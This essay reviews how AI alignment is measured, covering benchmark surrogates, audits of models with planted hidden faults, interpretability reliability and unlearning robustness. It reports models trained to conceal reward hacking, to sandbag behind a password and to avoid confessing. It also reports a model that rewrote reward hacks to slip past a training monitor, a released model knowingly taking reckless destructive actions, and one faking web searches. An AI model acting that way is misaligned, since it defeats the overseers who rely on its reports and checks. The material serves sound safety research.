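Much of the evidence about alignment comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A developer may report that a model gave harmful answers to 1% of test prompts, but the important measure is how much harm it does in use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls such a score a "proxy-of-a-proxy" because researchers first turn an abstract idea like safety into test scenarios, then reduce the model's behavior in those scenarios to a number. Only 38% of the benchmarks in that review explicitly grounded their definitions or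 measures in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the related point that people can detect a gap between a proxy and its target only by measuring both. Before the heart trial, doctors could see the extra beats disappear but had no controlled count of deaths.

A measurement can also predict an outcome well and still be a poor surrogate for it. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) discusses an AI model that predicts heart failure from electrical recordings of the heart. Comparing its predictions before and after treatment reveals a drug's effect only if the drug changes the risk through a mechanism that the model captures. Similarly, models that refuse more of a test's harmful prompts might do less harm in use, on average, but training a model on prompts that resemble the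 test could raise its score without changing the harm it does.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) works out what evidence would justify relying on the test score. The paper is about product changes at technology companies, but the reasoning also applies to alignment techniques. For a collection of past changes, an evaluator needs to know how far each one moved the test score and how far it moved the real outcome. If the two effects are closely related across many changes, the score can help predict how another change of the same kind will affect the real outcome. Agreement between an automated grader and human graders doesn't establish that relationship.

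Noise in either measurement makes the relationship look weaker than it is. If R² is the squared correlation between the true effects, the squared correlation in the data tends toward R² × κ₁ × κ₂, where each κ is the fraction of the variation in measured effects that comes from real differences rather than measurement error. In Schultzberg's worked example, R² is 0.6 and the two fractions are 0.8 and 0.5, so the squared correlation in the data is only 0.24. An evaluator who knows how noisy the measurements are can correct for this.

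A biased grader is a bigger problem. If it is less accurate on treated models than on untreated ones, it can make a harmful change look beneficial. Adding test questions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 experiments from the archive of Upworthy, a media website. The two measurements were weakly related, even though both were precise, and the resulting rule was to test every change in a live experiment. For alignment techniques, researchers usually have only the test score, so they can't do this calculation.

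### What a confirmatory trial would need

OpenAI has run something close to a confirmatory trial of its safety tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations between users and an older model, removed the older model's last answer and had a new model answer instead. They counted how often the new answers showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, used these rates as forecasts, and compared them with real use after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real figures, although they had updated their method after the model's release.

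OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's forecasts of misbehavior rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. But it predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search 1.7 times per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2. The simulation was most useful when misbehavior rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 such cases, while OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts did so in 7.

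Preregistration was useful here. The researchers had committed in advance to testing whether their forecasts beat the assumption that rates would stay the same as in the previous model, and overall the forecasts didn't. Without that commitment, a reader might have been satisfied with the strong correlation (0.91) between forecast and actual rates. But a forecast of no change would probably have correlated well too, because some kinds of misbehavior are consistently more common than others.

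The trial's outcome measure relied on AI graders to label both the simulated and the real conversations, so both counts would miss any misbehavior the graders couldn't recognize. The method also can't be expected to measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

Williams and colleagues were testing a forecast, but to confirm that an alignment technique works, researchers would need to compare models with and without it in similar real use, using a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the original benchmark. They would also have to keep checking afterward, because a company that releases models on test scores alone no longer runs the experiments that would show whether the scores still predict anything. Schultzberg therefore recommends running full experiments on a random share of the changes that pass the tests.

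Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends measuring a test's detection rate on a model known to have the fault. Evaluators also need the test's false alarm rate, because an attack that succeeds 90% of the time on safe and unsafe models alike can't distinguish them. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last answer, has run one trial, so evaluators who count each prompt separately exaggerate their sample size.

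### Navaie's code of evidence

Navaie's code of practice, published in July 2026, would bring some of medicine's research habits to alignment. Under its eight principles, researchers would (1) register their plans and release their code, data and models, (2) report failures and conflicts of interest, (3) claim no more than their evidence supports, (4) have an independent team try to overturn major safety claims, (5) keep their materials usable, (6) publish the results of attacks on their work, (7) keep a record of what they don't know, and (8) separate conjecture from fact. The eighth principle seems unsettled, because the scoring guide replaces it with a requirement to explain which decisions a claim can support.

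The demands increase with the stakes. Exploratory work mainly needs clear labels, while a claim that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures needs independent replication or an adversarial check. A claim used to justify a governance decision must normally meet all eight principles, and this would presumably apply to any claim used to justify making a technique mandatory. If publishing something would help attackers or expose trade secrets, researchers could share it with vetted outsiders instead.

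Navaie supports the need for the code with the ten-paper pilot, which found no independent checks. Its 95% interval is 0 to 27.8%, with the upper limit given by the standard formula for no cases in a sample of n, 1.96² / (n + 1.96²). The interval allows for chance in which papers were sampled, but not for mistakes in reading them. Only one person coded the papers, so the pilot can't show whether a second reader would have agreed. The sample included four papers on training from human feedback and only one on robustness. The pilot may also have missed later checks, because a paper can't cite a replication that appears after it. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations in some depth. A full study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is under way.

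Navaie also scored eight influential papers against the code and reports that independent verification was near zero in every field. The published averages are higher than that, between 0.75 and 1 out of 2 in three of the four fields. But a score of 1 means strong internal checks and no documented outside ones, so Navaie may still be right that there was little independent verification.

Nobody yet knows whether papers that follow the code are more reliable, so a high score is also a surrogate. Navaie proposes comparing matched papers, then running a trial in which some researchers adopt the code and others carry on as before. For now, Navaie describes the code as a proposal and not a validated intervention.

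### Where models differ from patients

Phase 3 trials take 38 months on average. The OpenAI study covered four successive model deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, so a trial that long could end with results for a model nobody uses anymore. There are also far fewer models than patients. A company can collect millions of answers from one production model, but these are more like repeated measurements of one patient than a trial of many. Training more models costs so much that the midtraining study mostly used only one per condition.

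It is also sometimes unclear what the trial should measure. A drug has a stated use, but as Weidinger and colleagues point out, developers deliberately leave the purposes of general AI systems open.

The most serious outcomes may be rare or may never have happened. Rare failures require very large samples to study, and nobody can run a trial that waits for people to lose control of an AI system. The FDA says that companies shouldn't use accelerated approval when a confirmatory trial is infeasible, so under that rule no surrogate for loss of control would qualify. Researchers can confirm that a technique reduces failures that do occur, such as cheating on coding tasks, but they can only argue about whether it would also prevent a catastrophe.

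A model may also behave differently when tested. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts and judge whether each came from a test, it identified 98.9 to 100% of those from traditional tests and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. But in the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, models did little better than chance at telling the institute's simulated coding sessions from real ones. Even so, the institute warned that a model inclined to sabotage safety research might do so only when highly confident that nobody would catch it. Randomization doesn't solve this, because treated and untreated models could both behave well until the trial ended.

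Defenders of the analogy can accept all of this and still argue, as Navaie does, that trials improve treatment decisions without covering every patient. Kaur draws a similar lesson from disasters such as thalidomide, after which medicine kept using trials but demanded that they be large enough to support the claims based on them. The heart trial tested a few drugs in one group of patients and followed them for only 10 months on average, but it still showed that a treatment was killing people.

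This reply is convincing for failures that are common enough to count and that models don't hide. Phased trials could catch many techniques that work only when their inventors apply them, much as phase 2 trials eliminate many drugs. The reply is much less convincing for a model that waits to misbehave until it is unobserved. A standards body could reasonably reject a technique for failing such trials, but it shouldn't treat a pass as proof that the model isn't deliberately hiding failures.

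## Interpretability audits tested on models with planted faults

Nobody has a list of the hidden faults in released models, so researchers who want to know how many an audit would catch have to plant some themselves. One group trains a model to misbehave in a particular way. Auditors who don't know the fault examine the model for a limited time and report what they think is wrong. The first group can then mark the report right or wrong.

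In the best-known exercise of this kind, held at Anthropic in 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated graders that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model. The three that could examine its weights and training data all found the planted objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and failed. Amodei wrote that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. This was encouraging, but the exercise covered only one model, and the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the result doesn't show how much looking inside the model contributed.

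All four teams also examined a faulty model, so the exercise couldn't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an exercise that included sound models. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. The researchers trained some models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, which let them confirm that the ability was still there. To mislead the auditors, they gave models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. The pass mark, set in advance, required the auditors to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that any sound model was, with evidence that a referee could follow.

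The auditors lost, flagging sound models and missing a sandbagging one. Detectors that read the models' internal activity worked better than studying transcripts, but the double negatives also triggered them. In a later phase, the auditors could train the models, and training on a single correct worked answer restored a sandbagging model's full performance. This training also improved some of the sound models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues used too few models and auditing teams (only one) to estimate a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

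### AuditBench

Exercises with human auditors are hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned the answer can't take the test again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 faulty models for it to examine.

The researchers started with the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B and chose 14 behaviors to plant in it. Some, such as constant flattery, show up in almost any conversation, while others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts. The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which researchers had observed the behavior.

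At first the models often confessed when asked, which made them unrealistically easy to audit. The researchers therefore rewrote the confessions to remove the admission and used them to train each model not to confess. The milder version of this training taught the model to imitate the rewritten answers, and the tougher version also penalized the original confessions. Combining fourteen behaviors, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession produced 56 models.

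The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then made ten guesses about the planted behavior. A run counted as a success if an AI grader judged any of the guesses correct. Sheshadri and colleagues tested ordinary chat alone and ordinary chat plus one of 12 tools. They ran each of these 13 configurations 16 times on every model, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

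Seven of the tools are black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. With prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format. Each of these three also has an automated version, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs and returns all the results. The seventh tool supplies transcripts from Petri, an automated program that puts models through risky scenarios.

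| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without automation | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The other five tools are white-box, meaning they read or change the model's internal activity. Sparse autoencoders break that activity into patterns that often match recognizable concepts. The logit lens shows which words the model ranks as most likely partway through its calculation. Activation oracles are models trained to describe another model's internal activity in plain language. Two kinds of steering shift the activity, one toward honesty and the other toward the state that accompanies a confession.

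How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had made the faulty model.

| How the fault was planted | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools, compared with ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
| Documents | Tougher | 3.5 percentage points worse |
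| Conversations | Tougher | 3.8 percentage points worse |

Tools that need access to a model's weights helped on the models that were already easiest to audit. On the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had the tougher training, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat on these models, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

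The 58% average covers equally uneven results. Automated text completion succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs with the two groups of document-trained models, which implies a rate of only about 31% with the conversation-trained ones. A tool that has a model continue raw text probably works best on a model that learned its fault from raw text. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their groups is most like a future frontier model, so a regulator wouldn't know which detection rate to rely on.

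### Why a good tool may not help the auditor

Several tools gave informative results when the researchers tested them in isolation but did little to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the trouble was that the agent underused its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway. Automation helped because it ran these tools for the agent.

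Other tools misled the agent. Models steered toward honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Agents that read the Petri summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with only ordinary chat, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri.

Good evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right guess. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder picked up patterns about the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong hint to someone who already knows the answer. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and failed to identify the cheating.

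When a white-box tool did help, it pointed to topics the agent could ask about. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed patterns related to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with automated prefilling and text completion, which don't look inside the model. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models that included this one, so these numbers may overstate how well the tools work.

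Sheshadri and colleagues expect that a stronger agent could close some of the gap. But a standard that requires only "use of interpretability tools" would be inadequate, because the same tool can help one auditor and distract another. The standard should require testing the whole procedure, including the person or agent that interprets the output.

### What a flag or a pass would mean

AuditBench can't show how often an audit raises a false alarm, because all 56 of its models have a planted fault. The agent always makes ten guesses, so it would presumably make ten about a sound model too. The 58% is the rate at which an agent names a fault it has been told exists, which is easier than deciding whether there is one.

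Suppose an audit really does detect 58% of faulty models, and assume it wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If it is used on 10,000 models, of which 200 (2%) are faulty, it flags 116 of the faulty models and misses 84. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 sound ones. Of the 606 flagged models, 116 (about 19%) are faulty. Of the 9,394 models that pass, 84 (about 0.9%) are faulty.

For a detection rate d, a false alarm rate f and a share p of models that are faulty, the general formulas are:

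- Share of flagged models that are faulty = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))
- Share of passed models that are faulty = (1 − d)p / ((1 − d)p + (1 − f)(1 − p))

A flag from this audit raises the chance of a fault from 2% to 19%. That is ample reason to investigate further, though about four in five flagged models would still be sound. A pass is much less useful because it only cuts the risk roughly in half.

Both results are worse under less favorable assumptions. With a false alarm rate of 30%, which AuditBench does not rule out, only about 4% of flagged models would be faulty. With a false alarm rate of 5% but the 22.2% detection rate from the hardest group, a pass would lower the risk of a fault from 2% to 1.6%.

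A second run of the same audit would mostly miss the same faults. Two runs would bring the risk down to about 0.4% if their misses were unrelated, but AuditBench gives good reason to doubt that they are. Using ordinary chat, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found the skepticism about regulation in only 1 of 16. An audit may catch one kind of fault nearly every time and another almost never, and the average detection rate hides this difference.

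### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

These numbers matter only if planted faults are about as hard to find as real ones. Models with planted faults can be unrealistic in ways that make an audit look better or worse than it is.

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes three checks for a model with a planted behavior. The model should show the behavior when it is supposed to, and not otherwise. It should keep the general abilities of the model it came from. Its written reasoning and internal activity should look natural, without an obvious mark left by the training. The paper's review of earlier work lists AuditBench as having measured only the planted behavior. In the corrected version of AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested three of their models on following instructions, and these kept 95.4% of the original model's performance.

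They made that correction because a mistake in the data for the tougher training had taught some models to continue past their own answer and write the user's next message. This appeared in about a fifth of the transcripts they checked. They fixed the data, retrained the models and ran the experiments again. A model built to have one known fault may therefore have others, and an auditor who reported one of those would have been marked wrong.

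Wang and colleagues also tested whether unrealistic models distort the results. They retrained 80 released models with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models, the logit lens also performed better on models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool can therefore look worse on a damaged model than it would on an undamaged one.

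A planted fault can also be easier to detect than a natural one. Training on a narrow set of material tends to leave a trace in a model's internal activity that white-box tools can read easily, and a natural fault might not leave one. Some researchers mix ordinary conversations into the training material to hide the trace. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the models' written reasoning became less natural in all six comparisons.

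They then built 163 medical models with biases about patients' gender, age or race. In models with the race bias, the Jacobian lens, the successor to the logit lens, revealed more about the bias when the model had better medical knowledge. In models with the gender bias, it revealed less when the model was better at conversation. These correlations don't prove that realism itself changes what an audit finds, but they make it hard to apply a simple correction, such as assuming that every published detection rate is too high.

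Taylor and colleagues also note that a model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might be easier or harder to catch than one trained directly to sandbag. It might be easier because auditors could read its written reasoning about sandbagging, which a model trained to sandbag doesn't need to produce. It might be harder because it adapted to the auditors.

Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on its model Mythos Preview suggests where researchers could find accidental faults for a more realistic test. The most concerning behavior in the early pilot came to light when staff used the model for complex work, not in the company's evaluations. A developer that finds such a fault could keep the faulty version and give it to auditors who haven't heard about the problem. A few dozen cases like that would be better evidence of an audit's readiness level than another large set of planted faults, though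 they would still leave out any fault that nobody noticed.

### Whether the internal evidence is good enough

An audit can also fail because its tools misdescribe what is happening inside the model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about a model's internals should meet three scientific standards before anyone uses it to evaluate the model. It should be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning that repeated runs identify the same mechanism and small changes don't overturn it. It should also be predictive, meaning that it can be used to predict what the model will do in untested situations.

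One example is a translation model that makes "the doctor" masculine in Spanish. Suppose an auditor finds a neuron that becomes active whenever this happens. If every doctor in the data is a man, the neuron might represent either doctors or men. Only a neuron that represents doctors would show that the model is guessing gender from profession. To find out which it represents, the auditor has to try sentences unlike those in the data, such as ones about men who aren't doctors.

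Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods, and none meets all three standards.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which make decisions through concepts labeled by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention, which shows what parts of the input a model draws on | No | No | No |
| Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from internal activity | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

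The ratings summarize an argument and aren't measurements, so another expert might fill in some cells differently. But evidence supports the low mark for sparse autoencoders. In one case that Lee and colleagues cite, researchers using chat data found a pattern linked to refusing requests, but it didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found a related problem in how researchers label these patterns. A sparse autoencoder can produce millions of them, far too many for people to name. One language model therefore writes a description of each pattern, and another scores the description by using it to predict when the pattern will be active. Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same patterns repeatedly while changing the collection of text, the random choice of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions, and the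 wording.

To measure consistency, they calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between patterns:

ICC = variance between patterns / (variance between patterns + variance within the same pattern)

A value near 1 means that a pattern keeps its score when the procedure changes, and a value below 0.5 counts as poor. For one common score, rewording the descriptions gave good values, 0.86 and 0.93, on the two models tested. But drawing a new random sample of examples gave values slightly below zero, so a pattern's score on one draw was essentially no use for predicting its score on the next. The ten best-scoring patterns from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Average scores stayed fairly steady throughout, so a report of averages alone would have hidden the problem.

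The study covered two fairly small models and tested whether the scores are consistent, not whether they are correct. It still matters for a standard because, if auditors use the scores to choose which patterns to investigate, two teams following the same instructions could investigate different patterns. A standard could specify the text and the sampling method, which would make the teams agree more but would not make the descriptions more accurate.

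How much this matters depends on what the auditor does with the evidence. In AuditBench, the agent treated a pattern as a lead and then questioned the model to check whether the behavior was real. An unreliable tool is acceptable for that, because a bad lead only wastes time. But when an auditor finds nothing and passes the model, there is no behavior to check, and the result depends entirely on whether the tools could have found a fault. The standards that Lee and colleagues propose are therefore much more important when an auditor passes a model than when it flags one.

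### Audits of released models in 2026

AI companies now publish alignment audits of their own models, mostly based on behavior. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an automated auditor gives the model a task in each of 16 scenarios, along with a chance to weaken some control over itself, though the task doesn't require it. Another AI model scores the model's behavior. One of the reported violation rates came entirely from a single scenario, which suggests that adding or removing a few scenarios could change the results a lot.

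Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, also relies on an automated audit of behavior. It includes the white-box work in a section on the assessment's reliability. This is sensible because the company rates the model among the most capable it has tested at controlling the content of its written reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents involving model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations.

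White-box analysis can sometimes answer questions that observing a model's behavior can't. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to meet a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware these were transgressive. A model that doesn't recognize a rule needs a different remedy from one that recognizes the rule and breaks it anyway. But researchers can't check such a finding against a known answer, as they can when the faults were planted.

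A company can publish detection rates for its own safety tools, though. For its April risk update, Anthropic tested the monitor it uses during training to catch reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. The monitor reliably caught about 90% of the hacks tested. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor had caught, with up to 50 attempts each and access to the monitor's reasoning. About 40% of them fell below the level that would count as a severe issue. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train models against the monitor. The monitor reads transcripts and isn't an interpretability audit, but it would be very useful to have detection rates with and without an adversary for interpretability audits too.

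### Whether to require these audits

In April 2025, Amodei argued against mandatory scans "at least at this stage," which left room for them later. In the meantime, he proposed that companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that they could learn from one another and the public could see who was being careful. In the same essay, he set a goal for Anthropic that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and he expected a full equivalent of a medical scan to take five to ten years.

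With 2027 a few weeks away, the published test results fall well short of that goal. White-box tools found fewer than half of the planted faults on average, even in the group where they helped most. But AuditBench used a small AI agent and a publicly available model, so it may understate what Anthropic can do with its own tools on its own models. Amodei's 2026 policy proposal would require scrutiny without first settling which interpretability method works. Developers would engage a qualified independent evaluator to review their evaluations and risk reports, and governments and industry would set standards for the evaluators.

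In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that much research on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior through its individual neurons and circuits, will ever prove useful. They think it unlikely that anyone could reduce a large model's terabytes of weights to an explanation short enough for a person to understand. Shortening the explanation would also leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks are. They point to a long record of promising methods that disappointed. Saliency maps, for example, are supposed to show which parts of an image a model relies on, but they barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

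Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection is strongest against the hope of fully understanding a model. An audit can be useful without full understanding, provided that its error rates are known. They favor a top-down approach that works with broad patterns across many neurons, which an audit could also use. AuditBench's results don't show which approach is better, because steering, which is close to what they recommend, produced both one of the best white-box tools (steering toward confession) and the worst (steering toward honesty).

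The case for requiring audits anyway is that they might catch something other checks can't. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research group FAR.AI, points out that black-box methods can't reach knowledge that a model holds but doesn't express. The sandbagging exercise gives this some support because reading internal activity picked up a fault that transcripts didn't reliably reveal. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes duties including testing for catastrophic risks, external evaluation, disclosure and accountability to government. An interpretability audit could add information to a package like that without being the only basis for a decision.

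Given the figures in the worked example, a flag would justify delaying a release while engineers investigate, but a pass wouldn't justify relaxing other checks. The burden on companies would depend on the false-alarm rate, which AuditBench can't provide. A developer that releases ten sound models a year would face a false alarm about once every two years if the rate were 5%, and three times a year if it were 30%.

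## Unlearning tested against attempts to restore what was removed

Testing unlearning is easier than auditing a model for hidden faults in that testers know what to look for, because the developer has named the knowledge or ability that should be gone. But a model can fail every question on a subject and still recover the knowledge after a little more training. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further.

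### How developers remove knowledge

The most direct method is to train the model against the unwanted material. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts text better, and this method adjusts them so that it predicts the unwanted text worse. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested a common version called gradient difference, which minimizes

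L = −L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget measures how badly the model predicts the material it should lose, and L_retain measures how badly it predicts a sample of what it should keep. L_forget has a minus sign, so L falls as the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted material. L also falls as the model gets better at predicting the material to keep, and the developer chooses α to set how much that counts. If α is zero, L includes no penalty for damaging other knowledge. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that the model then tends to lose unrelated knowledge too.

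Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disrupts the internal activity that carries the knowledge. The developer trains the model so that unwanted material pushes its internal activity in a random direction, while its activity on other material changes little.

A developer can also train a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the outputs of a model that has already undergone unlearning. This is a form of distillation, which companies already use to make smaller and cheaper models. It costs far more than the other two methods because the developer has to train a model almost from scratch.

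Filtering removes unwanted material from the training data before the model can learn it. It is the natural comparison for unlearning because a filtered model shows how a model behaves when it never learned the material, though filtering isn't strictly unlearning. Its main drawback is that a developer who discovers a gap in the filter has to retrain the model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that this is often prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

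### Why a good score before further training proves little

A full test of unlearning measures how much of the target ability the model has lost, how much of its other abilities it has kept, and how much further training it takes to restore the target ability.

Researchers usually take the first two measurements from benchmarks. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing questions about weapons themselves would have helped attackers, so experts wrote questions about related knowledge, such as the precursors and components of something dangerous. Successful unlearning should lower a model's score toward 25%, the score expected from guessing, and leave its score on a general test about the same. Li and colleagues also introduced an early form of RMU, which greatly reduced the WMDP score and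 mostly preserved general ability. They reported that neither adversarial prompts nor simple probes of the model's internal activity could recover the knowledge.

The results are very different when models are trained further. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about a billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their own method, DETER, filters out medical documents and trains the model against some of them at regular intervals throughout initial training. The table shows results for their largest models. The middle columns give the increase in error on test questions compared with an ordinary model, so a good method has a high number for medicine and low numbers elsewhere. The last column gives the number of tokens of medical text each model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as the ordinary model.

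| Method | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge | Tokens needed to restore medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

RMU took about 14 times less training to undo than DETER. An evaluator who looked only at medical ability and general knowledge would probably still choose RMU, because it damaged medical ability the most and reduced general knowledge no more than DETER did. DETER's advantage over plain filtering also grew with model size, from about 3 times as many tokens for the smallest models to 20 times for the largest.

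### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

RMU can score so well and fail so quickly because unlearning methods change what a model does, which is often possible without removing what it knows. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with an idealized experiment. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave nearly identical outputs, even on Korean text. Judged by outputs alone, unlearning can't look much better than this. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

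The researchers also trained a fresh model to imitate the English-only one, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. All three models behaved alike before the Korean training, so questioning them could not have shown which one still had traces of Korean in its weights. The results were the same when the researchers used multiplication and division instead of Korean.

Deeb and Roger devised a test for real unlearned models, which have no perfect comparison. They collected facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. If the model could now answer those questions, the answers must still have been in its weights, because the retraining hadn't supplied them. Under their strict formal definition, a method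 has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if the final weights would have been the same, apart from chance, had the true answer been 1949.

They summarize the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Most of the knowledge from the model's initial training remained after unlearning. The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested, including gradient difference and RMU, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

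A standard shouldn't copy this formula unchanged, because it counts correct guesses as recovered knowledge. Suppose the original model scores 65% on four-choice questions. A model that knows nothing would score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 38% (25/65). Subtracting 25 points from both scores corrects for this. It lowers a recovery rate of 88% to about 80%, which still means the unlearning failed.

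Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning looked more robust when they had first taught the model the facts in a short extra round of training. Planted knowledge may therefore be easier to remove than knowledge the model learned in its initial training, which is the kind developers want to remove. Interpretability audits have a similar problem with planted faults.

Distillation into a fresh model is the most convincing solution so far to the problem of hidden knowledge, but it takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues developed a version that needs less. It partly scrambles the weights of an unlearned model, then repairs the model by training it to imitate the unscrambled version. More scrambling makes the removed ability harder to restore, but the repair then takes more compute. In tests on small models with artificial tasks, the strongest setting matched the robustness of perfect filtering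 with 60 to 80% of the compute needed for retraining. On WMDP, with a model of two billion parameters, the method resisted restoration better than ordinary unlearning but lowered the general score by 4.88%, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair training.

Some newer methods are designed to make the weights harder to retrain. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that after further training on 60 samples, a model unlearned by a standard method answered 63% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, compared with 36% for a model with the added protection. That is a large improvement, but training on 60 samples is a very small attack.

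### How large an attack filtering can survive

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of filtering. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

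O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated text quickly undid those later safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge. This is an important advantage because ordinary customers often retrain models for harmless reasons.

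However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied with the question. One of the added safeguards reduced this problem, but every combination of defenses failed when the researchers both trained the model further and gave it reference text.

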